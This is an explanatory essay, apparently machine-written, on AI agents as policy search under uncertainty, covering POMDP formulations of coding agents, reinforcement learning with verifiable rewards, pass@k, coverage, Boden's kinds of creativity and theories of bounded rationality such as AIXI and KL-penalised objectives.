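# AI agents as policy search under uncertainty, and whether they can find anything new

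## What is policy search, and what would count as a new policy?

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task by acting, reading the result and acting again. In most current agents, a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, chooses the actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for each history of observations. Policy search means trying candidate policies and using the results to find one that scores well. The term is older than today's agents. *Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs* (2015) describes the aim as finding a policy that uses the information currently available to choose actions that maximise expected reward, where reward is a number that measures success.

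The search takes place under uncertainty because nobody knows at the start which candidate is best. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) defines a search method as one that takes a set of candidate policies and returns a probability for each. If the method solves the problem completely, only optimal policies have a probability above zero. Otherwise, some uncertainty about the best policy remains.

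Researchers who accept this description still disagree about what such a search can find. Some think an agent built on a language model only produces options that its training data already made likely. Others think trial and error with a reliable score can lead to policies that the data did not contain. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "new" has at least four meanings in this debate.

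### A coding agent as an example

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that fixes bugs in Python software. The agent receives a bug report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and an isolated copy of the software. It can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), search and open files, replace a range of lines, and submit its work. The fix counts as successful if it passes a set of automated tests.

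Golubev and colleagues write this task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A decision process is a mathematical model of a situation in which each action changes the state of the world and may earn a reward. "Partially observable" means that the agent never receives the full state. The parts are as follows:

- The state, z, is everything in the software environment: the file system, the source code and the running processes.
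- An action, a, is a command that the language model writes, sometimes with reasoning in front of it.
- An observation, o, is what the command prints, including error messages. The very first observation is the fault report.
- The transition rule, T(z′ | z, a), gives the probability that action a turns state z into state z′. A similar rule gives the probability of each observation.
- The reward, R, is 0 at every step before the last. At the end it is 1 if the repaired program passes the tests and 0 if it fails.

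The history at step t is the list of observations and actions so far, h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). The policy, π(a | h), gives the probability of each next action after that history. A complete run, from the report to the submission, is a trajectory. Suppose the report describes a date function that fails in leap years. In one trajectory, the agent might search for the function, open the file, write a short script that reproduces the fault, change a line, run the script, read a new error, change a second line, and submit. Policy search is the search for a policy whose trajectories earn the highest reward on average.

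The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in a fully observed process, the present state contains everything needed for a good decision, so the past adds nothing. When the agent observes only part of the state, it may need a memory or a policy that depends on the whole history. In software repair, for example, a project may have thousands of files, and *daVinci-Dev* (2026) points out that the agent has no information at first about which of them matter. Opening a file may therefore be the most useful step in the run, even though it changes nothing in the program.

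Papers write this differently. *BOAD* (2025) treats software repair as a fully observed process, with a policy that depends on the state alone. *ProgAgent* (2026) keeps partial observation but includes the interaction history in the state. These differences in notation matter less than the difference between agents and models that answer in a single step. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the older practice of training on single responses as a "degenerate" decision process, which ends after one step, before the model can use any result.

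### Three places where search happens

Training, the slowest of the three, searches by changing the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. Golubev and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model that solved about 11% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs, on the first attempt. They ran it ten times on each of their training tasks and trained it to imitate the 6,548 trajectories that passed the tests, which raised the figure to about 20%. They then used reinforcement learning. The current policy produced ten trajectories for each task, and the training made those with rewards above the average of the ten more likely and those below it less likely. This raised the figure to 39%.

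This method gets no training signal from a group of ten trajectories that all earn the same reward, so Golubev and colleagues dropped such groups. In the later stage of training, they also removed tasks that the agent had never solved. The search is therefore limited by coverage, meaning how much probability the starting model already gives to good answers.

An agent can also search within a single run, while its weights stay fixed. It tries a repair, runs the tests, reads the error and revises. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes the mechanism as ordinary text prediction in a loop, in which the surrounding program executes the code that the model writes, adds the output to the model's next input, and repeats. The policy does not change during a run, since it already specifies how the agent responds to every possible history. The agent is searching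 for a course of action that solves the task. Some agents organise this search explicitly. AIDE, one of the systems in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026), keeps a tree of complete solutions to a machine-learning problem and always expands the one with the best score so far.

Finally, the search can range over whole agents, or over the programs and instructions that define them. *BOAD* searches for good teams of sub-agents, each of which does part of the work and then returns control. It treats the choice among designs as a bandit problem, the standard model of choosing between options with unknown payoffs when trials are limited. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to much simpler policies, each a list of numbers short enough to fit in a language model's input. Each list's score is its average reward over several runs, because the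 result of a single run might be due to luck.

The three searches can be nested. A trained model may run inside a loop that revises its work, and another search may have selected that loop. A claim that "the model" found or could not find something is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which search was involved. A system that writes, tests and revises a hundred candidates may routinely find a solution that a language model would almost never write in one attempt.

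### What a structured environment fixes

The underlying view is that an agent searches for reward within bounds set by its environment. A structured environment fixes in advance the permitted actions, the tools, how it responds to actions, and the measure of success. In *SWE-Master* (2026), another software-repair agent, the actions are commands to navigate files, edit them and execute programs, and a run ends when the agent submits or reaches a step limit. The agent chooses neither the tests nor what counts as passing them. Limits on information, time and computing power, the subject of bounded rationality, narrow the search further.

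A fixed set of actions can still allow a vast number of behaviours. With only 20 possible commands and 50 steps, there are about 10⁶⁵ different sequences, far too many to write down or try. Real coding agents have even more choice, because a shell command can create a new program and run it. With a handful of tools, they can therefore do nearly anything the computer can compute within its limits of time and memory. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* uses a much more tightly structured environment. For tasks with continuous states, it considers only linear policies, which multiply features of the situation by weights and add the results. If the best policy has another form, searching among linear ones will never find it. *Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs* gives the same warning about any method that fixes the form of its policies beforehand.

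Success needs to be defined as carefully as the actions, because the search selects whatever earns reward. Golubev and colleagues ran the tests for their training tasks 50 times and discarded tasks whose results varied, since some rewards would otherwise have depended on luck.

### Pre-training, verifiable rewards and pass@k

A language model acquires its first policy before any reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the model learns from a vast body of text to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

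P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A command to a computer is also a string of tokens, so the same product gives the probability of each action. A pre-trained model with tools attached is therefore already a policy, though perhaps a poor one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from this base model and makes its attempts more likely when an automatic check marks them correct. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, state the aim as follows. Let q be the base model's distribution over answers y to a question x, and π the distribution after training. Training then tries to maximise the average of

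R(x, y) − (1/β) log [π(y | x) / q(y | x)]

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term, which some recipes leave out, penalises movement away from the base model, and a larger β makes the penalty weaker. For a single question with q held fixed, the best solution multiplies the probability of every correct answer by a common factor and scales the wrong answers down to make room. Suppose that correct answers together have a probability of 10%, and that β gives them nine times their former weight relative to wrong ones. They then have a probability of 50%. In this ideal case nothing moves from zero to more than zero, and the correct answers keep their proportions among themselves. Actual training can depart from the ideal, because all questions share the same weights and an improvement on one can carry over to others.

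The usual measure of what a model can reach with repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An answer with a 1% chance per attempt turns up within 100 attempts about 63% of the time. The same calculation doesn't work on an average success rate when tasks differ in difficulty. The agent trained by Golubev and colleagues solved 39.0% of SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt and 58.4% within ten. If every task had the same 39% chance, ten attempts would have solved over 99%, so the tasks must differ sharply, with the agent solving some almost every time and others almost never. The untrained model solved 11.4% at the first attempt and 31.0% within ten, which means that it could already sometimes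 make many of the repairs that the trained agent makes at the first attempt.

### Exact support and practical reach

It is tempting to ask whether a solution lies outside the base model's support, the set of outputs to which the model gives more than zero probability. For a language model the answer is nearly always no, for a reason that has little to do with ability. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

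P(token i) = e^{score i} / (sum of e^{score j} over all tokens j)

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token gets a positive probability. The probability of a text is the product of finitely many token probabilities, so Wu and colleagues conclude that such a model gives positive probability to every finite output that the rules of generation permit. These outputs include a correct proof of a hard theorem and every wrong proof of the same length.

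Most of these probabilities are too small to matter. An answer of 300 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability below 10⁻⁹⁰, so in practice it will never be sampled. But a question may have very many correct answers, and their probabilities add up. Wu and colleagues therefore check whether the combined probability of all correct answers to a question exceeds a chosen threshold. RLVR can raise the combined probability above that threshold without changing the exact support.

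The softmax argument has exceptions. Developers can block certain tokens or limit the length of an answer. Many systems also remove the least likely tokens before sampling. With a "top-p" setting of 0.95, for example, the system keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and sets the rest to zero. Anyone who runs the model can change that setting without training, so a zero of this kind is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

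Whether a policy is out of practical reach is therefore usually the better question, and the answer depends on how many attempts are feasible. Wu and colleagues define a model's empirical support as the questions it answers correctly at least once in a stated number of attempts. A million attempts may be practical when a computer can check each one in a fraction of a second. A single run of the machine-learning agents that Bhushan and colleagues studied could take eight hours, so a success rate of one in a thousand would be close to useless.

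### Four senses of "new"

A policy may be new in the sense that the training data did not contain it. The direct test is to search the data, but outsiders can seldom do this. Researchers commonly test the agent instead on tasks that the trainers held back or that arose after they collected the data. Golubev and colleagues kept the May and June tasks from the SWE-rebench collection out of training, and their agent solved 35.0% and 31.7% of them respectively. The agent cannot have learned those particular repairs in that training, but the repairs may still follow patterns that appear thousands of times elsewhere in the data. Researchers who use such a test have to state whether they are checking for new text, a new method or a new underlying idea, because a long text can have wording that appears nowhere in the data and still contain nothing unfamiliar.

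A policy may also be too improbable for the base model to produce in practice. This can be tested by sampling many times and counting the successes. If every attempt fails, success may still be possible, but the result limits how likely it can be. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.037%, or one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats a question as beyond a search agent's boundary when a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer. By the same calculation, eight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. That may be good enough for a training signal, but it is poor evidence that a model cannot do something. With thousands of attempts, the model may also guess the right answer by luck, and a checker that looks only at the final answer can then make the question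 seem solvable for the model when it isn't.

In another sense, a policy is new when no person has produced it before. Testing this means comparing the policy with the record of human work, so the test is only as good as that record. Bhushan and colleagues used competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, where between 877 and 3,747 public solutions were available for each task. Their procedure finds the human solutions closest to the agent's and has a language model rate the difference from 0 to 4. They also rated solutions that agents had written for a different competition, which scored 2.39 on average, against 1.42 for the most original agent working on the right task. Bhushan and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the agents' originality was not just a matter of straying from the task. But an irrelevant solution can easily score high, so the test also needs a measure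 of usefulness. A solution that is absent from Kaggle may also already exist in the research literature or in the private work of companies.

Lastly, a policy may lie outside the search space, so that the procedure could not propose it even with unlimited attempts. Showing this requires writing down what the procedure can generate and proving that the policy is not included, because sampling cannot establish it. The proof is simple for a search restricted to linear policies but much harder for an agent that can write and run programs. The result holds only for that procedure, since a different search in the same environment might propose the policy immediately.

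| Sense of "new" | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the training data | Search the data, or use tasks that were held back or arose later | Whether a similar method was in the data |
| Too improbable for the base model | Sample a stated number of times and calculate a ceiling on the success rate | Whether a larger budget or another setting would succeed |
| New to human history | Compare with a collection of human work | Unpublished work, and work outside the collection |
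| Outside the search space | Prove that the procedure cannot generate it | What other procedures could generate |

In practice, something can have one of these properties without the others. A routine repair to last week's program is absent from the training data, but the model is quite likely to produce it. An obscure fact may be in the data and still be so rare that the model almost never recalls it. A well-equipped search may find a result new to human history in an afternoon. In much of the dispute about whether agents find anything new, one side offers evidence for one of these properties while the other side denies a different one.

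### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Many papers borrow their terms from the philosopher Margaret Boden. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas, and distinguishes two kinds of novelty. A P-creative idea (P for psychological) is new to the person who has it, while an H-creative idea (H for historical) is one nobody has had before. H-creativity matches "new to human history", with the added condition of value, which the reward stands in for in policy search. P-creativity has no exact counterpart, but absence from the training data comes closest if training counts as the model's past experience. Bhushan and colleagues use "P-creative" more narrowly, for a solution that differs from the agent's earlier attempts in the same run, so a textbook method could qualify.

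Boden also distinguishes three ways in which new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own generative rules. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move was startling but legal. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which led to a new field of chemistry.

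*Precis of The creative mind* (Boden, 1994) distinguished "improbabilist" creativity, which makes new combinations, from "impossibilist" creativity, which produces ideas that a conceptual space could not have generated before. This resembles the difference between a policy that is too improbable to be found and one that is outside the search space. The match is imperfect because Boden counted exploration as impossibilist, although a space's rules already allow the points in it that no one has visited.

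Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, made the scheme more exact by separating the rules that define what belongs to the space, the rules a particular creator follows to move through it, and the rules for judging the results. An idea can therefore belong to the space but be unreachable for a particular creator. An expert organist and a beginning student both work under the rules of a Bach chorale, but only the organist can harmonise one at sight. Reinforcement learning on a fixed task resembles a student learning to do this, because it changes the technique without changing the rules of the task, and may make new results reachable.

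Wiggins then argued that transformation is itself exploration, one level up, of a space of possible rules. Boden replied that a real difference remains, because only transformation changes any of the initial rules. But Boden conceded that the boundary is not clear-cut. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, and someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

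*Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) turns Boden's three kinds of creativity into search procedures for a language model. It divides the conditions on a solution into fixed requirements and assumptions that can change. The combinational procedure brings in a mechanism from a distant field. The exploratory procedure looks for solutions similar to a known one under the same assumptions. The transformational procedure rewrites an assumption and then solves the altered problem. Its solution lies outside the space defined by the original assumptions but inside the language model's own space of outputs, because the model generated both the new assumption and the solution. Whether a policy counts as transformational therefore depends on which space is meant.

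Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that present agents achieve combinational and exploratory creativity but not the transformational kind. They reason that fixed tools embody a field's existing understanding, and that any new tool an agent writes still comes from a probabilistic model of human language. The softmax argument weakens the second step, because such a model makes unprecedented text unlikely without excluding it, and a search with a good checker is designed to find unlikely things. Their conclusion may still be right if it means that agents rarely achieve transformational creativity, but that would have to be measured. Franceschelli and Musolesi suspect that no systematic test is possible, because the examiner would first have to devise the larger space in which the answer lies, which is already a transformational act. They expect that people would instead recognise such creativity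 when it appeared, for instance in a new programming paradigm or a novel non-Euclidean geometry.

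## How do limits on knowledge and computing shape an agent's search?

A real agent knows only part of what it needs to know and has limited time to work out the rest. Theories of bounded rationality describe how well it can choose under these limits. They are easier to understand if we first consider an agent with unlimited computing power.

### AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody can run

AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each environment gets a weight that depends on the length of the shortest program describing it, and every extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*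 (2011) reduces the choice of a policy to one line. If p_j is the weight of environment j, and R_ij is the total reward that policy i earns there, the agent picks the policy i with the largest value of

Σ_j p_j R_ij

As observations come in, AIXI updates the weights and plans again. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. An agent built for one environment may still do better there.

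AIXI cannot run on any computer because it would need to know which environment programs eventually produce an output. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) points out that there is no general way to tell whether a program will halt. Hutter also defined a computable version that limits the programs' length and running time, but it is far too slow to be practical, since there are about 10³⁰ different programs of even 100 bits. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore presents AIXI as a formal definition rather than an algorithm.

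AIXI helps separate the limits on knowledge from the limits on computing. Like any agent, it starts without knowing its environment, and it handles this by weighing the possibilities, but it assumes unlimited computing power.

### Satisficing and bounded optimality

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that real decision-makers "satisfice", meaning that they stop searching once they find an option that meets a preset standard, rather than looking for the best one. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, illustrate this with an urn of numbered balls. A person draws balls, puts each one back, and keeps the highest number seen so far. In one simulation, the numbers run from one to ten and the highest are rare. Each draw adds less to the expected result than the one before, and if each draw also subtracts 0.02 from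 the result, it is best to stop after about 35 draws.

However, calculating that stopping point also takes computation. An agent that tried to work out the ideal amount of thinking would face a harder problem than its original one, and would then have to decide how long to spend on that problem. Because of this regress, researchers still disagree about whether satisficing is a form of constrained optimisation or an alternative to optimisation.

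Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by optimising the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs that it can run, and E the set of environments that the agent may face. V(l, M, E) is the expected value of running program l, including the consequences of answering late. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

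l* = the l in L_M with the largest V(l, M, E)

Chess illustrates the definition. A program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected score against a given group of opponents under tournament rules, and that program is bounded-optimal even if it often misses the best move.

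The best program for an agent depends on the machine it runs on. Russell and Subramanian consider three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the agent should run the 5-second procedure. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second procedure takes 3.5 seconds and becomes the right choice. They object that Simon's approach adjusts only the standard at which the agent stops and leaves the rest of its design fixed.

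Bounded optimality is a standard that nobody knows how to meet in most cases. Russell and Subramanian construct optimal programs for simple agents that run a fixed sequence of procedures, such as a machine that sorts mail. For more complex agents, designers or a training process still have to search among possible programs, with limited computing power of their own.

### Putting a price on information

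The third approach penalises the agent for departing from its initial behaviour. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, start with an agent that draws candidates at random until one falls within a target set. If the target has probability p, the agent needs 1/p draws on average. They look for a penalty that depends only on p, rises as p falls, and adds up over stages. Narrowing the candidates to a tenth, and then to a hundredth of what remains, should carry the same total penalty as narrowing them to a thousandth at once. Only a logarithm has these properties, so the penalty must be proportional to −log p.

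The same reasoning extends to a whole policy. Let y be a strategy, r(y) its reward, π_ref(y) its probability under the agent's initial or "reference" policy, and π(y) its probability after the search. The average of log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] under π is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows as π gives more weight to strategies that the reference policy made rare. With a price of β for each unit of divergence, the agent maximises

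J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here a larger β keeps the agent closer to the reference policy. Ortega and Braun use β for the inverse of this quantity, as do Wu and colleagues in the RLVR formula given earlier.

The best policy follows in four steps:

1. The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so the two sums combine into J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log {π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)]}.
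2. The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not usually add up to 1. Let Z be their sum. Dividing each product by Z gives a proper set of probabilities, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. Replacing each product in step 1 by Z π*(y) gives J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π*(y)].
4. The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal. J is therefore largest when π = π*.

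Hence

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Each strategy's final probability is proportional to its initial probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often uses the objective that produces this weighting, with the base model as the reference policy that supplies the initial probabilities.

### An example with two strategies

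Suppose an agent can follow one of two strategies, one that earns a reward of 1 and another that earns nothing. The formula multiplies the odds of the rewarded strategy by exp(1/β).

| Initial probability of the rewarded strategy | β | Odds multiplied by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| One in a billion | 0.2 | 148 | About one in 7 million |
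| One in a billion | 0.04 | 72 billion | 98.6% |
| Exactly zero | Any positive value | Any factor | Zero |

In the second row, the agent stops at 60% because going further would increase the divergence penalty by more than the expected reward. At 60%, the expected reward is 0.60 and the penalty is about 0.42, which leaves 0.18. If the agent followed the rewarded strategy every time, the expected reward would be 1 and the penalty would be 0.2 × log 100, or about 0.92, which would leave only 0.08.

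The last two rows matter most for the dispute about novelty. No reward can raise a probability of exactly zero, but a strategy that starts at one in a billion can become the agent's normal behaviour. The formula assumes that the agent already knows every strategy's reward. A learner that has to try a strategy to discover its reward would need about a billion attempts to find this one, so in practice it may never reinforce it.

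Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to sample from π* without calculating it. The agent draws strategies from the reference policy until it accepts one, and it accepts each with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the second row of the table, the agent always accepts the rewarded strategy and accepts the other one 0.7% of the time, so it stops after 60 draws on average. With β = 1, it is much less selective and stops after fewer than three on average. This is a form of satisficing in which the agent accepts or rejects a mediocre strategy by chance.

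When an agent acts over many steps, the penalties for departing from the reference policy add up, so modest departures at each step can put a long strategy out of reach. Suppose only one sequence of 50 actions succeeds, and the reference policy takes each action with a probability of one half. The whole sequence then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Even with β = 0.04, the best policy follows it less than once in 10,000 runs.

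### Recent accounts of AI agents

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) builds these limits into its definition of an agent. Foster proposes that a conventional computer process executes a program, while an agent pursues a goal under bounded resources. In this account, part of an agent's work is to decide how much computation, money, risk and human attention to allocate to each decision. Foster also says that agents generate policies while they run, whereas older systems carried out policies that a developer had written. "Policy" here means a course of action, unlike the policy defined earlier, which stays the same throughout a run. Foster grants that the model is a fixed function during use, and presents the scheme as conceptual, without a formal model.

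In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) objects that AIXI leaves out the work an agent saves by doing a calculation once and reusing the result. He defines an agent's capability by the least work it needs to reach a given level of performance with a given amount of outside information. In one example, an agent must find the single correct string of n bits by testing the candidates in order. Without help, it may need up to 2ⁿ tests, and each bit that someone reveals halves that number. For 20 bits, it may need up to about a million tests without help and about a thousand after a ten-bit hint.

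Sunehag treats sampling separately. Two versions of a model may produce the same correct answer with different probabilities, such as 10% and 40% per attempt. To succeed at least 90% of the time, the first version needs 22 attempts and the second needs 5. Training that turns the first version into the second reduces the number of attempts needed without making a new answer possible.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a bounded agent by its results instead of its resources. The definition uses a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n, where depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must reach in sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, a bounded agent must succeed at least 60% of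 the time.

They prove that the policy of any such agent contains a model of its environment. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. For n greater than 1, an outsider who can observe what the agent does when given various goals can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101. In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. In a simplified version, the goals would be to make a lever work at most k times in n pulls or to make it work more than k times. A competent agent picks the goal more likely to succeed, so the value of k at which it switches goals indicates how often the lever works.

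The theorem implies that an agent must have learned how its environment behaves to be reliably good at many kinds of long tasks. Richens and colleagues also prove that this does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which can be optimal even if their policies contain no information about the transition probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The proof covers only finite environments that the agent fully observes, which excludes the software-repair tasks described earlier. It also shows only that the policy contains the information, not whether the agent uses it to plan. An agent may also be missing rare transitions,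 because the possible error is large relative to a small P. That could matter in a search for unusual strategies, which may depend on rare events.

### Does the penalty measure computing cost?

Divergence is most closely linked to computation when an agent samples blindly from its reference policy, but even then the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 doubles the penalty but takes a hundred times as much computing.

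The link is much weaker when an agent can use a better method. Sunehag gives the example of a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that all change together by a fixed rule. Predicting one cell 1,024 steps ahead takes 524,800 updates if a program simulates every step. For this rule, a short program can get the same answer by combining two of the starting cells. The answer's divergence from any reference policy is the same either way, but the short program does far less work. Similarly, storing a language model's intermediate results saves computation without changing the probability of any output.

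Ortega and Braun's *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) leaves to future work how divergence relates to the time or memory a computation needs, as does their 2012 paper. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) notes that many researchers treat the divergence as a generic proxy for the resources that processing uses. It also describes another reading, in which the divergence limits how much information can pass from the decision to the action.

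In language-model training, the penalty corresponds even less closely to the computation used. A network does about the same amount of calculation per token whether its policy is close to the reference or far from it, and developers choose β themselves. The penalty is best understood as a measure of how far behaviour has moved from the reference. It still matters for novelty because it determines how much reward a rare strategy needs before training will make it common.

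### Does the framing predict anything?

Ortega and colleagues concede in a footnote that, for any policy, someone can construct an objective that the policy maximises. In the formula above, setting r(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] makes π the best policy, provided that π gives positive probability only to strategies that the reference policy also allows. Anyone who infers the rewards from the behaviour can therefore explain whatever the agent does as optimal.

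Their answer to the regress problem has a similar consequence. They suppose that the agent tries to maximise its reward until it unexpectedly runs out of resources. Only an outside observer sees a trade-off between reward and cost. On this view, the agent never calculates the objective, which describes the result of its search.

The formula makes predictions if researchers measure its parts separately. Suppose training with a reward of 1 raises one strategy's probability from 1% to 60%, which implies a β of 0.2. Another strategy with the same reward that starts at 2% should then reach 75% against an alternative that earns nothing. If it reached 40%, the formula would be wrong for that system. Shared weights could easily cause such a failure in a neural network.

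In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) calculate the value that an agent loses by taking an action other than the best one. They predicted that this loss would rise when the environment changed after training, and fall with more varied training and with techniques that keep the network's value estimates simple. Experiments in two small simulated worlds, Taxi and Cliff Walking, agreed with all of these predictions. But the measure ignores the computing needed to find the best action, so an agent that had no time to look for it scores the same as one that had time and wasted it.

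*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) comes closer to testing boundedness itself. It divides the effort an agent uses on a task by the minimum necessary, so a score of five means the agent used five times as much as it needed. The minimum is hard to establish. As Sunehag points out, one successful run shows only that the minimum is no greater than the effort that run used. To show that it is no smaller, someone has to rule out every way of succeeding with less effort.

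The clearest evidence that limits change which search works best comes from a simulation. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of simple optimising programs on 30 mathematical tasks, varying how far each program could search in one step and whether it took account of the others' choices. When a program could search 10% of the range in either direction, groups of eight whose members ignored one another scored 0.956, against 0.896 for groups in which every program took account of all the others. When the limit was 0.1%, the groups whose members ignored one another did worse, scoring 0.628 against 0.674.

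Meluso and colleagues suggest that information about the other programs helps a program with a very short reach find the right direction, but gives a program with a longer reach too many variables to search at once. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, and none of the programs was a language model. A designer who ignored the limit on search would still have chosen the wrong kind of group in one of the two cases.

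## How far does the pre-trained model determine what search can find?

An agent that learns by trial and error must produce a successful strategy before training can reinforce it. Its first attempts come from the base model, so the base model's probabilities determine how long its first success takes. Several recent theorems make this argument precise, and together they are the strongest theoretical case that agents draw on what pre-training already made likely.

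### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how far a base model is from a target policy. Let π_ref(y | x) be the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, and π*(y | x) the probability under the policy that training aims for. The coverage coefficient is

C_cov = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over all x and y

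If the target policy always gives a particular response, and the base model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient is at least 10,000. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance, so a small coefficient means good coverage.

The target is the best policy under the divergence-penalised objective from the previous section, where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, that policy never raises a probability by more than a factor of exp(R_max/β), so C_cov cannot exceed that factor either. In the earlier example with β = 0.2, a strategy rose from 1% to 60%, which gives a coefficient of 60 against a ceiling of 148. For the strategy that rose from one in a billion to 98.6%, the coefficient is nearly a billion and the ceiling is 72 billion.

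### The coverage profile and best-of-N sampling

The coefficient depends entirely on the worst response to the worst prompt. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a finer measure, the coverage profile, which records how often the ratio is large:

Cov_N = the probability that π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≥ N, for a random prompt x and a response y drawn from the target policy

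Best-of-N draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scorer recognises correct answers perfectly, best-of-N succeeds whenever at least one of the N responses is correct.

Suppose there are 100 questions with one correct response each, and the target policy always gives it. The base model gives the correct response a probability of 10% on 70 questions, 0.1% on 20 questions and one in a million on the last 10. The coverage coefficient is a million because of those last 10. The coverage profile at N = 100 is 30%, since the ratio of the target policy's probability to the base model's is at least 100 on 30 questions. Best-of-100 fails on about 28% of all the questions. At N = 10,000 the profile is 10%, and best-of-N fails on 9.9%.

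The profile and the failure rate are close because good coverage is sufficient for success and, when no other response is correct, also necessary. If the ratio for a response is below N, the base model gives that response more than 1/N of its probability under the target policy, so a few times N samples will almost always include a response as good as the target's. If the ratio is far above N, N samples will almost certainly all miss unless another response is correct. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a number of samples proportional to N, best-of-N falls short of the target policy by Cov_N, up to constant factors.

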